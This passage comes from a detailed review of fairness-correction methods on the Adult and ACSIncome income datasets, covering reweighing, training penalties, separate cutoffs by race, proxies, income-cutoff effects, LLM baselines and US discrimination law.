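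The invented town suggests why. Reweighing gives White high earners there a weight of 0.90 and White low earners 1.05, while Black high earners get 1.80 and Black low earners 0.85. These weights reduce the race-blind gap from 6.3 points to 6.0, and that drop is almost exactly the 0.3 points that came from the degree acting as a proxy for race. In general, reweighing removes the value of a feature that predicts income only because it predicts race. Such a feature is unrelated to income within either group, and weighting makes group unrelated to income, so the feature no longer helps the model predict income. A degree also predicts income within each group, and reweighing mostly preserves that relationship.

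A dataset with weak proxies for race should therefore show a small effect. In the California version of ACSIncome, where removing race made more difference, reweighing reduced the largest gap between any two groups from 35.3 points to 29.0, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a more forceful method called massaging. A first classifier ranks everyone by their chance of a high income. The method then relabels the highest-ranked low earners in the disadvantaged group as high earners, and the same number of the lowest-ranked high earners in the other group as low earners. Removing the racial gap from Adult's labels would take about 610 changes in each direction. The relabeled people are near the decision boundary, where a model's predictions flip most easily.

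A related method duplicates and deletes records near the decision boundary without changing any labels. In a test on Adult with sex, it reduced a decision tree's gap between men and women from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree used sex as an input, but Kamiran and Calders report very similar results when they withheld it at prediction. They did not test race on Adult.

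Massaging makes the most sense when the labels record biased decisions, such as which applicants a company hired. A relabelled applicant gets the decision that an unbiased company might have made. Adult's labels are based on the incomes that people reported to the Census Bureau. Even if an employer underpaid someone, a label showing that they earned less than $50,000 is correct, and a model trained on the massaged label learns something false about them.

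### Penalising the gap during training

Constrained training leaves the data alone and changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. An ordinary logistic regression chooses its weights to minimise a loss, a number that grows as its probabilities get further from the true labels. Kher and colleagues added a second term:

loss + η × (average score of white people − average score of non-white people)².

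The algorithm can now reduce the total either by predicting better or by bringing the two averages closer together, and η sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. Because the difference is squared, the penalty has a strong effect when the gap is large and very little when it is small. The algorithm needs race to calculate the two averages during training, but race isn't one of the features, so the finished model doesn't require it.

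The table compares these models with race-blind boosted trees from the same paper. In the last two rows, the trees' scores stay the same, but a single new cutoff, chosen to shrink the gap, applies to everyone.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 85.43% | 9.15 |
| Penalty, η = 3 | 85.13% | 3.56 |
| Penalty, η = 10 | 84.77% | 1.23 |
| Penalty, η = 30 | 84.49% | 0.35 |
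| Penalty, η = 100 | 84.37% | 0.74 |
| Boosted trees, usual cutoff | 87.47% | 9.46 |
| Boosted trees, new cutoff for everyone | 85.72% | 5.40 |
| Boosted trees, more extreme cutoff for everyone | 79.50% | 1.34 |

The weakest penalty removes more than half of the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, or about 59 extra mistakes among 19,537 people. The strongest penalty leaves a slightly larger gap than the second-strongest. This can happen because the penalty is based on average scores in the training data, while the gaps in the table are calculated from yes-or-no predictions for people outside that data.

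Changing the cutoff for everyone loses much more accuracy than penalising the model. Narrowing the gap to about 1.3 points by changing the cutoff lowers the boosted trees' accuracy by 8 points, while the penalised logistic model reaches a similar gap and loses less than 1 point. The penalised model therefore can't simply be making fewer high-income predictions and must be ranking people differently.

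Of the models Kher and colleagues trained on Adult, the logistic model with η = 30 is best for anyone willing to lose more than about 0.37 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one point. Otherwise, some version of the boosted trees is better. Kher and colleagues did not train boosted trees with a penalty, which might have beaten both.

A developer can also set a limit, such as a gap of at most 2 points, and ask for the most accurate model within it. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, show that for every limit, there is a set of penalty weights that leads to the same best result. In adversarial training, another variant, a second model is trained to predict each person's race from the first model's predictions, and the first model is trained both to be accurate and to make the second model fail.

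Adult is an easy case for all of these methods. On ACSIncome, the same penalty with η = 3 reduced the gap from 36.1 points to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 76.5%. On COMPAS, η = 100 reduced the gap from 26.2 points to 6.4, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 57.5%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Kamiran and Calders proved that if a classifier starts out perfect, the lowest possible cost of reducing its gap is

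loss of accuracy = share of the smaller group × reduction in the gap.

Closing a gap between two groups takes the fewest changed predictions when the changes are all in the smaller group, because each one moves that group's rate more. For a perfect classifier, the loss of accuracy equals the smaller group's share of the data multiplied by the gap. Closing the racial gap in Adult would therefore lose about 1.5 points of accuracy (14.5% of 10.1 points), and closing the gap between men and women would lose about 6.5 (33.2% of 19.5 points). Real classifiers usually lose less. Correcting for race seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on Adult partly because the dataset has few non-white people, so mistakes about them barely affect the overall accuracy.

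### Separate cutoffs for each group

The third kind of method starts from a trained model that gives each person a score. The developer sets a cutoff for each racial group so that the same share of each group passes. To equalise opportunity instead, the developer sets the cutoffs so that the same share of known high earners in each group passes. A new person then passes if their score meets the cutoff for their race.

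The first few changes barely reduce accuracy. Someone just below a cutoff of 50% has nearly even odds of being a high earner, so changing the prediction from "low" to "high" is about as likely to fix a mistake as to make one. The loss of accuracy grows as the cutoff drops further and includes people with lower scores.

Kher and colleagues did not test separate cutoffs on Adult, but their figures allow an estimate of the effect on accuracy. Closing the boosted trees' gap by lowering only the non-white cutoff would change the predictions for about 270 of the 2,850 non-white people in the test data. If those people had a 35% chance of a high income on average, about 81 more predictions would be wrong, and accuracy would fall by about 0.4 points. On the three datasets in their paper with small initial gaps, Kher and colleagues report that separate cutoffs achieved parity while lowering accuracy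 by at most 0.1 points.

Kamiran and Calders accept that other methods can at best approach the performance of such rules, but still reject them. They find it contradictory to use a protected attribute in decisions that are supposed not to depend on it, and they worry that an organisation could be held legally responsible for "reverse discrimination". They therefore use the attribute only in training. A later section covers whether the law really favours that choice, but there is also a technical objection to it.

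### Acting through proxies

The objection comes from *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley. They considered methods that use the protected attribute in training but not at prediction. If the trained model has to select equal shares of two groups without using group membership as an input, it has to favour features that are more common in one of them. It therefore still treats the groups differently, but through inaccurate proxies. Members of the disadvantaged group who lack the favoured features can end up worse off than before.

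Their simplest demonstration used simulated hiring data. An ordinary classifier selected applicants by work experience, and men had more of it. A classifier trained for parity also rewarded long hair, which had nothing to do with the job but was more common among women. This narrowed the gap between men and women, but the classifier also helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary one would have hired. They found similar reordering in real applications to a computer science master's programme, after adding artificial discrimination against women to the labels. They concluded that separate cutoffs are preferable because they are more accurate and make the different treatment explicit.

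The town can illustrate how large these effects might be. Suppose that 80% of Black workers and 20% of White workers live in the South of the town and the rest in the North, whatever their education, and that where people live has no influence on income. An uncorrected race-blind model with a cutoff of 45% selects the 360 workers with degrees. Suppose the model must instead select the same share of each group, while still selecting 360 people in total. The table shows whom the most accurate race-blind and race-aware models would then select, with ties broken at random.

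| Workers | Black | White | Selected by the race-blind model | Selected with separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, South | 32 | 64 | 100% | 100% of Black, 90% of White |
| Degree, North | 8 | 256 | 78% | 100% of Black, 90% of White |
| No degree, South | 128 | 96 | 26% | 20% of Black, no White |
| No degree, North | 32 | 384 | None | 20% of Black, no White |

Both models select 36% of each group. The race-blind model does this by making workers in the South more likely to be selected. Black workers with degrees who live in the North are less likely to be selected than under the uncorrected model, although the correction was meant to help Black workers. About 25 White workers without degrees are selected because they live in the South. With separate cutoffs, no Black worker is worse off than before the correction. Accuracy falls from 70.4% before the correction to 67.8% with separate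 cutoffs and 66.2% with the race-blind model.

Newer theory shows that a better algorithm would not avoid this. Let r(x) be the chance of a high income for someone with features x. For demographic parity between two groups, the general result of Yang and colleagues reduces to selecting a person if

r(x) + k × [P(Black | x) / P(Black) − P(White | x) / P(White)] > c,

where c is the cutoff and k is as large as parity requires. The bracket measures how much more typical the features are of Black workers than of White workers. So the most accurate race-blind model that achieves parity works out how likely each person is to be Black and adjusts their score accordingly. In the town, k is about 0.105. Workers in the South without degrees have a 14% chance of a high income, and the formula raises their score to 39%. It lowers the score of workers in the North with degrees from 50% to the same 39%,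 which is why the model has to pick at random among both.

If the model receives race, the probabilities in the bracket are 0 or 1. Everyone in a group then gets the same adjustment, which is equivalent to using separate cutoffs. Generali Lince and colleagues use the same bracket for models that predict a number, building on a proof by Vincent Divol and Solenne Gaucher that the best model without the attribute implicitly infers it. They also warn that guessing each person's group and applying group-specific corrections based on those guesses does not, in general, achieve parity.

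How much harm a race-blind correction does in practice depends on the proxies, and for race on Adult they are weak. Penalising a model can also reduce the gap in a less troubling way, by making it rely less on features that favour white people and predict little. But native country reveals much more about Asian-Pacific Islanders than about Black people, so when a model is trained for parity between white and non-white people, much of the reduction could come from raising immigrants' scores. The 3.56-point gap would then look like a success while Black people born in the United States, whose incomes are furthest behind, gained little. Measuring the gap separately for Black people would show whether this happens, but Kher and colleagues don't report it.

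### Altering a proxy instead of deleting it

Sharma starts from the other end and changes the proxies before any model uses them. Sharma's adjuster keeps the feature and adds a correction to each person's value:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features).

The function g can be a neural network or a set of boosted trees. Its training balances keeping the corrections small against lowering the highest share of the protected group in any range of the feature's values, which Sharma's detection test measures. Training requires data on race, but applying g to a new person doesn't.

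Sharma tried it on ACSIncome for California, where people without a high-school diploma are unusually likely to belong to the census category "some other race". Deleting education lowered an income classifier's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows how much of that difference the neural-network version kept.

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share in any range | Share of the AUC difference kept |
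|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 100% |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 89% |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 77% |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 51% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Deleted | 11% | 0% |

The group makes up about 12% of the records, so after the strong adjustment no level of education says much about membership. Random noise hides membership less well and destroys most of the feature's value. (An even lighter adjustment kept 98% of the difference but hardly changed the group share.)

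However, a flexible enough income model can undo this adjustment. The model receives the adjusted education value together with the other features, and g depends only on those other features, so the model can calculate g, subtract it and recover the original value exactly. The adjustment makes education less revealing of race on its own, which is all that Sharma's test checks, but education and the other columns together reveal as much about race as before. Some of the retained AUC may come from the model partly undoing the correction. Sharma's results also don't include the racial gap in the predictions, so they don't show whether the adjustment makes any difference to the people in the group.

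### Eight corrections and a language model

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* reports the broadest recent test on Adult's race task, comparing eight conventional corrections with eight ways of prompting a large language model. The conventional results are averages over four types of model and three random splits of the data. The researchers gave the language model, GPT-4o-mini, each record as a sentence listing the person's features and asked for a prediction, in most cases after showing it 16 labelled examples.

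| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no correction | 84.9% | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 84.7% | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Changing predictions afterwards to equalise error rates | 84.1% | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.7% | 21.3 | 16.1 |
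| GPT-4o-mini, examples balanced by race and income | 76.4% | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples chosen by an automated search | 80.4% | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The conventional methods all lose little accuracy, and the choice of fairness measure matters more. Adversarial training nearly closes the demographic parity gap but widens the equal opportunity gap, probably because the latter changed direction. When base rates differ, selecting equal shares of both groups usually means finding a larger proportion of the high earners in the group where they are less common. The published gaps have no sign, so the table doesn't show whether the direction changed.

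Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why corrections so often move unfairness around. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole and prove that

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × [P(non-white | high earner) − P(non-white | low earner)].

Miscalibration here is the difference in actual outcomes between people of different groups with the same score, and imbalance is the difference in scores between people of different groups with the same outcome. Both are weighted averages, so opposite errors can cancel out. If accuracy and the population are fixed, the total of the two terms is fixed too, and a method that reduces one has to increase the other. A method that also makes the scores less accurate increases the total. The experiments on Adult, which used sex as the group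 attribute, followed this pattern for most of the standard corrections.

The identity gives another reason why race is the milder problem on Adult. Non-white people make up 9.3% of high earners and 16.1% of low earners, a difference of about 7 points. Women make up 15.1% and 38.9%, a difference of about 24 points. At the same level of accuracy, the total unfairness to split between the two terms is less than a third as large for race as for sex.

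The language model performs poorly on almost every measure. Without examples, it is about as accurate as predicting a low income for everyone, and its demographic parity gap is more than twice that of an uncorrected conventional model. The automated search chose 16 examples, all non-white high earners, which reduced the gap to 5.6 points. But the published scores imply that this version correctly identifies only about a third of the high earners, compared with about 60% for the uncorrected conventional models. A model that predicts a high income for few people tends to have a small gap, whatever it has learned about race.

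The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the race task, the conventional corrections still had smaller gaps than the language models, by 60% on average for demographic parity and 39% for equal opportunity. Stronger models have come out since and might do better. Part of the language models' disadvantage is that a prompt with 16 examples uses almost none of the training data. Fine-tuning them on the full training set helped a good deal, but across the study's six tasks it gave no significant advantage in fairness over the conventional methods.

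Earlier studies had found language models promising for this kind of work, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* attributes much of the difference between their results and its own to the test data. Those studies used artificial test sets in which every group was the same size and half of each group were high earners. The language models' demographic parity gaps for race and sex were on average 138% larger on a random sample of Adult than on a balanced set of this kind. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have a 10-point gap by race on a random sample, but it would have no gap on a balanced set.

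## How the $50,000 cutoff and the 1994 sample shape the findings

Balancing the test set changes the racial gap by changing who is in the set. Adult's creators also affected the gap when they chose which survey respondents to include and replaced each person's income with a label for whether it exceeded $50,000. The file doesn't contain the original incomes, so for 25 years researchers could not easily test how much the cutoff mattered.

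### Tracing Adult to its source

Ding and colleagues recovered the incomes by finding the survey that Adult came from. The dataset's notes mention only a "1994 Census database", which is ambiguous because the Census Bureau publishes several kinds of data. The notes for a related dataset, which Kohavi also helped create, led them to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used for the official US unemployment figures. Adult is an extract from the survey's 1994 annual supplement, which has extra questions.

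The survey file has more than 400 variables, and their names and codes differ from Adult's. For each of Adult's 15 columns (14 features and the label), Ding and colleagues searched for candidate variables and translated their codes by hand. They accepted a candidate only if every row in Adult had a counterpart in the survey that matched on that column and on all previously accepted columns. Thirteen columns passed. Native country matched very closely, but only after they counted people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown". They found no exact match for the survey weight.

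Becker had used the weight to decide which records to keep, so the rebuilt dataset has 49,531 rows instead of the original 48,842. It includes incomes in dollars, so researchers can choose any cutoff.

### High accuracy and missed high earners

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for everyone is therefore correct for 76% of all people and 88% of Black people.

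This explains why a standard logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained on Adult was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) than overall (85%), even though models more often do worse for disadvantaged groups. The model beat the program that always predicts "low" by 9 points overall but by only about 3 points for Black people.

An accuracy of 91.4% means 86 mistakes per 1,000 Black people, about 120 of whom are high earners. If every mistake were a missed high earner, the model would miss 72% of them. In the notation of the first section (b for the base rate, t for the share of high earners identified and f for the share of other people wrongly labelled as high earners),

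share of wrong predictions = b(1 − t) + f(1 − b).

When b is small, missing most of the high earners adds little to the total.

Ding and colleagues also trained boosted trees on the rebuilt data and measured t for each group. The trees identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. The table shows those rates applied to 1,000 people from each group.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
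| High earners | 250 | 120 |
| High earners identified | 145 | 56 |
| High earners missed | 105 | 64 |
| Accuracy if there were no other mistakes | 89.5% | 93.6% |

The trees miss more than half of the Black high earners, a larger share than they miss among White high earners, but these misses lower accuracy less for Black people than for White people. Someone who compared only accuracy would conclude that the trees work better for Black people.

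### Moving the cutoff

With the incomes restored, Ding and colleagues varied the income cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained boosted trees at each value. They then applied three corrections aimed at demographic parity: learning fair representations, a constrained training method, and separate decision thresholds for each group.

Accuracy, the gaps, and the effect of the corrections all changed substantially with the income cutoff. Achieving parity lowered accuracy much more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000. Under constrained training for demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cutoff rose. At the highest cutoffs, there were so few high earners that the methods could hardly be compared on equal opportunity. A correction that seems to barely reduce accuracy on Adult could therefore reduce it much more if the question were who earns more than the median.

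All of these plots compare men and women. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test by race in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, a study of how anonymising data affects fairness. They set the income cutoff at every tenth percentile in both the rebuilt Adult and ACSIncome, and repeated each experiment 40 times. They report that, for both race and gender, the gaps are generally largest when the cutoff is near the median and smaller when it is below the 30th percentile or above the 70th. Adult's cutoff, at the 76th percentile, is in the range where gaps tend to look small.

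Demographic parity gaps can differ widely between income cutoffs. With the cutoff at the median and no anonymisation, Arcolezi and colleagues found a gap of 38 points between men and women. Decision trees trained on the original Adult labels, which use the $50,000 cutoff, had gaps of 16 or 17 points.

The results for race are in graphs, but a rough calculation suggests the likely size of the cutoff's effect. Suppose the logarithms of White and Black incomes follow bell curves of equal width. If 25% of White people and 12% of Black people earn above $50,000, the gap in the labels is 13 percentage points. With the same curves, a cutoff near the median would give a gap of about 20 points. A very low or very high cutoff would give almost no gap, because nearly everyone in both groups would be on the same side of it.

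Arcolezi and colleagues advise against splitting incomes at the median because the disparities are greatest there. This seems like the wrong advice for anyone who wants to detect disparities, since moving the cutoff changes nobody's income. Their other recommendation, to test several cutoffs, is better.

### Race categories and small groups

Even with a better cutoff, Adult would contain few people from most racial groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, American Indian people make up 0.96% of the records and the "Other" category 0.83%. The official test set has 16,281 rows, so about 156 describe American Indian people. If 12% of them are high earners, the equal opportunity measure for this group depends on about 19 people, and a different prediction for one of them changes the result by about 5 percentage points.

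The estimates for Black people are also imprecise. In the cutoff experiment, Ding and colleagues tested their models on 13,755 people, of whom probably about 160 were Black high earners. The 11.5-point difference between the shares of White and Black high earners identified therefore has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Merging the smaller groups gives a larger sample but partly hides the income gap for Black people. *FairTest* (2015), which introduces a tool for finding disparities in data, reports that in half of Adult's records, 88% of Black people, 75% of White people and 73% of Asian people had incomes below the cutoff. Asian people were slightly more likely than White people to be high earners. The paper also reports a particularly strong disadvantage for Black people among workers under 42 who worked less than 55 hours a week, especially federal employees.

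Some researchers drop the smaller groups instead. Simson and colleagues examined how papers handled race in COMPAS, which has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that gave enough information, 38 dropped groups, 20 merged them and one kept all six. None of the 58 that changed the categories kept Asian or Native American people as separate groups.

The census records Hispanic origin separately from race, and Adult omits it, so Hispanic people can appear in any of the five racial categories, including White. The country column shows who was born in countries such as Mexico or Cuba, but no column identifies Hispanic people born in the United States. Omitting Hispanic origin is especially unfortunate because the March 1994 survey added 2,500 housing units to collect more reliable information about Hispanic people. The White category also includes people of Middle Eastern and North African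 origin, which Simson and colleagues note is true of US government classifications in general. If people in these groups earn less than other White people, including them lowers the White average and narrows the measured gap between White and Black people.

### Missing values, weights and filters

Researchers often delete records with missing values, which can also affect the results. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) shows that the gaps are unlikely to be random, since about 6% of records lack both work class and occupation. If the deleted people differ from the rest in race or income, deleting them changes the base rates that fairness measures depend on.

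Researchers also usually ignore the survey weights, so the extra housing units from 1994 count as much as any others. This matters little when comparing two algorithms on the same rows, but more when using Adult to describe the country, because an unweighted gap describes the people in the file rather than American workers. Adult also covers only people with jobs, so it cannot show racial differences in employment.

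Papers differ in their income cutoffs and their rules for including people. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) tested the effect of changing both on newer census data. When the inclusion rules differed, results were not comparable even with the same cutoff.

Simson and colleagues found an even larger effect in Bank, a dataset about telephone marketing. Nine papers had prepared the data in seven ways. They recreated all seven versions, trained 13 models on each, and ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order. The average for fairness was 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. Bank has no race column, and Adult might be more stable. But papers on Adult also differ in which rows, features and racial groups they use, so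 anyone claiming that one method is fairer than another on Adult needs to report all of those details.

### A reported income is not a decision

Adult's label is also an unusual thing to predict. It records the income people reported to an interviewer, which respondents in household surveys tend to understate, and doesn't reflect a decision to give or refuse them anything. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task "contrived" and says it has little social use, while COMPAS and German Credit involve predictions that courts and banks want.

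A high income prediction could help people in some of the uses researchers have proposed and hurt them in others. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank looking for reliable borrowers, where a high prediction would benefit the applicant. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) connects the same task to funding for food, housing and health care, where a person predicted to have a high income might lose help.

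The made-up classifier from the first section shows how much this matters. The table applies its predictions to three uses.

| Use of a high prediction | Possible concern | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a loan | High earners who get no offer | 40% | 50% |
| Refuse public assistance | Low earners who lose help | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Start a tax audit | People who face an audit | 20% | 10% |

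The predictions are the same in every row. They disadvantage non-white people when used for loans, but burden white people more when used for assistance or audits. "Equal opportunity" suits the loan because it measures how often people who deserve the benefit receive it. For public assistance, the relevant mistake is labelling a low earner as a high earner, which equal opportunity does not measure. Fairness papers usually treat a prediction above $50,000 as the favourable outcome without naming a use, so a gap on Adult does not by itself show that anyone would be harmed.

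### A newer and larger dataset

ACSIncome, the intended replacement for Adult, comes from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires recipients to respond. The 2018 version of ACSIncome has 1,599,229 records according to the original paper and 1,664,500 according to one table in a revised version of the paper. The copy that Fairlearn distributes also has 1,664,500. ACSIncome includes people older than 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100.

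The ten features are age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship, weekly hours, sex and race. Race has nine categories, including one for people of two or more races, and occupation has more than 500. The data cover all 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The standard task keeps the $50,000 cutoff, but users can change it.

Because incomes rose after 1994, the $50,000 cutoff is now much closer to the middle of the income distribution. About 37% of people in the 2018 data earn more than that. This shift alone can make the racial gap look larger than in Adult. Under the bell curves from the earlier calculation, moving the cutoff from the 76th percentile to the 63rd would raise the gap from 13 points to about 17 without any change in inequality.

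Models trained on the newer data still identify a smaller share of Black high earners. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) found the same in a smaller sample from the American Community Survey.

| Data | White high earners identified | Black high earners identified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Adult, 1994 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| ACSIncome, 2018 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |
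| American Community Survey sample of 38,869 people | 79% | 68% | 11 points |

Ding and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor the passage of time removed the disparity. They contrast this with face recognition, where IBM greatly reduced its errors for dark-skinned women by collecting more varied photographs. A clear photograph contains enough information to identify a face, so a good enough system can approach zero errors for every group. But ten facts about a worker don't determine their income, so some errors will remain, and a developer has to consider whom they affect. The figures don't show that the disparity grew, however, given the margin of error in Adult and the change in what $50,000 means.

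### States, years and corrections

ACSIncome is large enough to compare places. Ding and colleagues measured the demographic parity gap between White and Black people and tried two corrections, first for the whole country and then for each state separately.

| Correction | Accuracy, nationwide | Gap, nationwide | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
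| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate cutoffs by race | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Learning fair representations reduced accuracy by 3 points nationwide and barely narrowed the gap. Separate cutoffs closed the gap but reduced accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with the previous section's estimate of about 0.4 points for Adult. Both corrections worked better state by state.

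The national figures average over large differences between states. Separate cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in the rest, accuracy and the racial gap could each rise or fall, and a model with no gap in the state it was trained in could have one in another. Time made less difference. A model trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap stayed almost constant.

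The newer data also allow researchers to study groups that barely appear in Adult. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) uses data from 12 western states and combines only the smallest racial categories. The smallest of its six groups still has 4,879 people in the training data, with a base rate of 22.9%, compared with 39.8% for everyone else. Kher and colleagues counted Hispanic people as a separate group in California, where that group makes up about a third of the records. The largest gap between any two groups in their analysis was twice the national gap between White and Black people.

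Some recent work avoids the cutoff by predicting income itself. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports average incomes in California of $70,039 for White people and $50,985 for Black people, after limiting the influence of the top 1%. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also predicts income in California, without race as an input, and compares results both across White, Black and Asian people and between white and non-white people. Predicting the amount keeps information that an above-or-below-$50,000 label discards. If a model underestimates a Black worker's income by $15,000, the usual task counts no error when the actual and predicted incomes are both below $50,000.

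### Problems with ACSIncome, and reasons to keep Adult

ACSIncome addresses the problems of the data's age and sample size better than the others. Its standard features still don't include Hispanic origin, so researchers have to add it from the survey. They can also choose different states, years and cutoffs, which makes it easier to produce results that can't be compared. *Where to Intervene?* uses only Utah, sets the cutoff at the state's median of $38,000 and studies gender. Adding columns can also introduce errors. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* describes how the Folktables software renumbers the rows after filtering, so a researcher who takes income or race directly from the original file can attach them to the wrong people. Its authors noticed the error only because income seemed almost unrelated to education or hours.

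The data are also entirely American, a limitation that Ding and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) adds other datasets for this reason, though it tests ACSIncome for gender rather than race. The label is also still a reported income. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) suggests that an employer might use such a model to predict a new employee's salary, but also says it is debatable how sensible the existing fairness datasets are. An employer who set pay this way would risk repeating whatever discrimination affected earlier salaries.

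*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls ACSIncome a larger, modern version of Adult, which fairly describes both its advantages and its limits. Ding and colleagues intended ACSIncome for testing methods, which they distinguish from social scientists' use of census data to study inequality.

There is still a case for using Adult for that narrower purpose. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that it describes real people, records protected attributes and has different base rates across groups. Using a familiar dataset also gives readers some assurance that a researcher didn't invent data to suit a new method. The survey advises scepticism towards broad claims about the real world based on such a test. Comparison with older papers is a good reason to report one result on Adult, provided the rows, features and racial groups match. The rebuilt version makes it easy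 to add results for other cutoffs, using almost the same people.

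## The dispute over removing or keeping race

Researchers can keep or drop Adult's race column freely because nobody's loan or job depends on the result, but banks and employers are constrained by discrimination law. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, such as charging a borrower more because of their race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. The nearest EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

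The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about Duke Power's job requirements. To work in its best-paid departments, people needed either a high-school diploma or passing scores on IQ and mechanical-aptitude tests. Black employees met this requirement at little more than a tenth of the rate of White employees. According to Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, the Court held that such a requirement is unlawful unless the employer can show a business necessity. An employer whose hiring model uses education as an input faces the same question of whether business necessity justifies it.

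A company has to know how its decisions affect each racial group to avoid disparate impact, but it may prefer not to know anyone's race to avoid disparate treatment. People have resolved this tension by removing race, removing both race and its proxies, using race only for audits and training, or using race in predictions.

### Removing race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders to base credit decisions on race, so they leave it out of their models. Weerts and colleagues report that most scholars think leaving race out is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone deliberately picks other features to disadvantage a group.

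The main argument for removing race is equal treatment, since two applicants who differ only in race get the same answer. Removing it also protects privacy, because an organisation that never records race can't leak or misuse it. In Höltgen and Oliver's census experiments, leaving out race narrowed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

But a model that applies one rule to everyone can still be systematically wrong about a group. The race-blind model in the invented town overestimated Black workers' chance of a high income. With other data it could underestimate that chance, and an organisation without information on race would not notice either error.

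Defenders of removing race can reply that discrimination law was never meant to maximise accuracy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that the law restricts the use of race even when race helps to predict something a bank legitimately wants to know, and thinks this is right. On this view, losing some accuracy is acceptable to avoid judging people by their race. This reply does not address the complaint that errors may go unnoticed, but a lender could keep race out of its model and still hold it separately to audit for them.

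### Removing the proxies as well

Many people want to remove both race and the features that can stand in for it. In a 2026 study, affected people wrote their own fairness criteria, often by excluding features. This approach is easy to specify and doesn't require choosing between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

Some lenders also screen the features in their models for links to protected attributes. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Reviewers typically start by asking whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then check how strongly it correlates with a protected attribute. Some institutions keep colour-coded lists in which red features may not be used in models, yellow ones need more analysis, and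 green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

It is hard to know where to stop removing proxies. Hellman explains that if the law banned zip codes, a learning algorithm would find other features that correlate with race slightly less well, and would find more if those were banned too. Each removal can also discard legitimate information, as removing the degree column did in the invented town. Supporters of removal can reply that only true proxies need to go, but they then have to choose among several competing definitions of a proxy.

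In a 2012 paper on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve Board economists Robert Avery, Kenneth Brevoort and Glenn Canner examined how much of a feature's predictive power came from standing in for a protected attribute. They re-estimated their model in ways that removed the attribute's influence. In the invented town, the degree's coefficient falls from 0.314 to 0.30 once the model includes race, so about 4% of the original coefficient comes from the degree acting as a proxy for race. The economists found no evidence that credit scoring had a disparate impact by race or gender, but did find a limited one by age.

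Under a related definition from the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, as Hellman summarizes it, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals who is likely to carry the gene.

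Hellman objects that this definition misses zip codes in lending. A zip code would still help predict repayment among people of the same race, because it also reflects wealth and income. A historical definition, such as the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's, would include it. She counts a feature as a proxy if past discrimination against the group explains which people the feature picks out.

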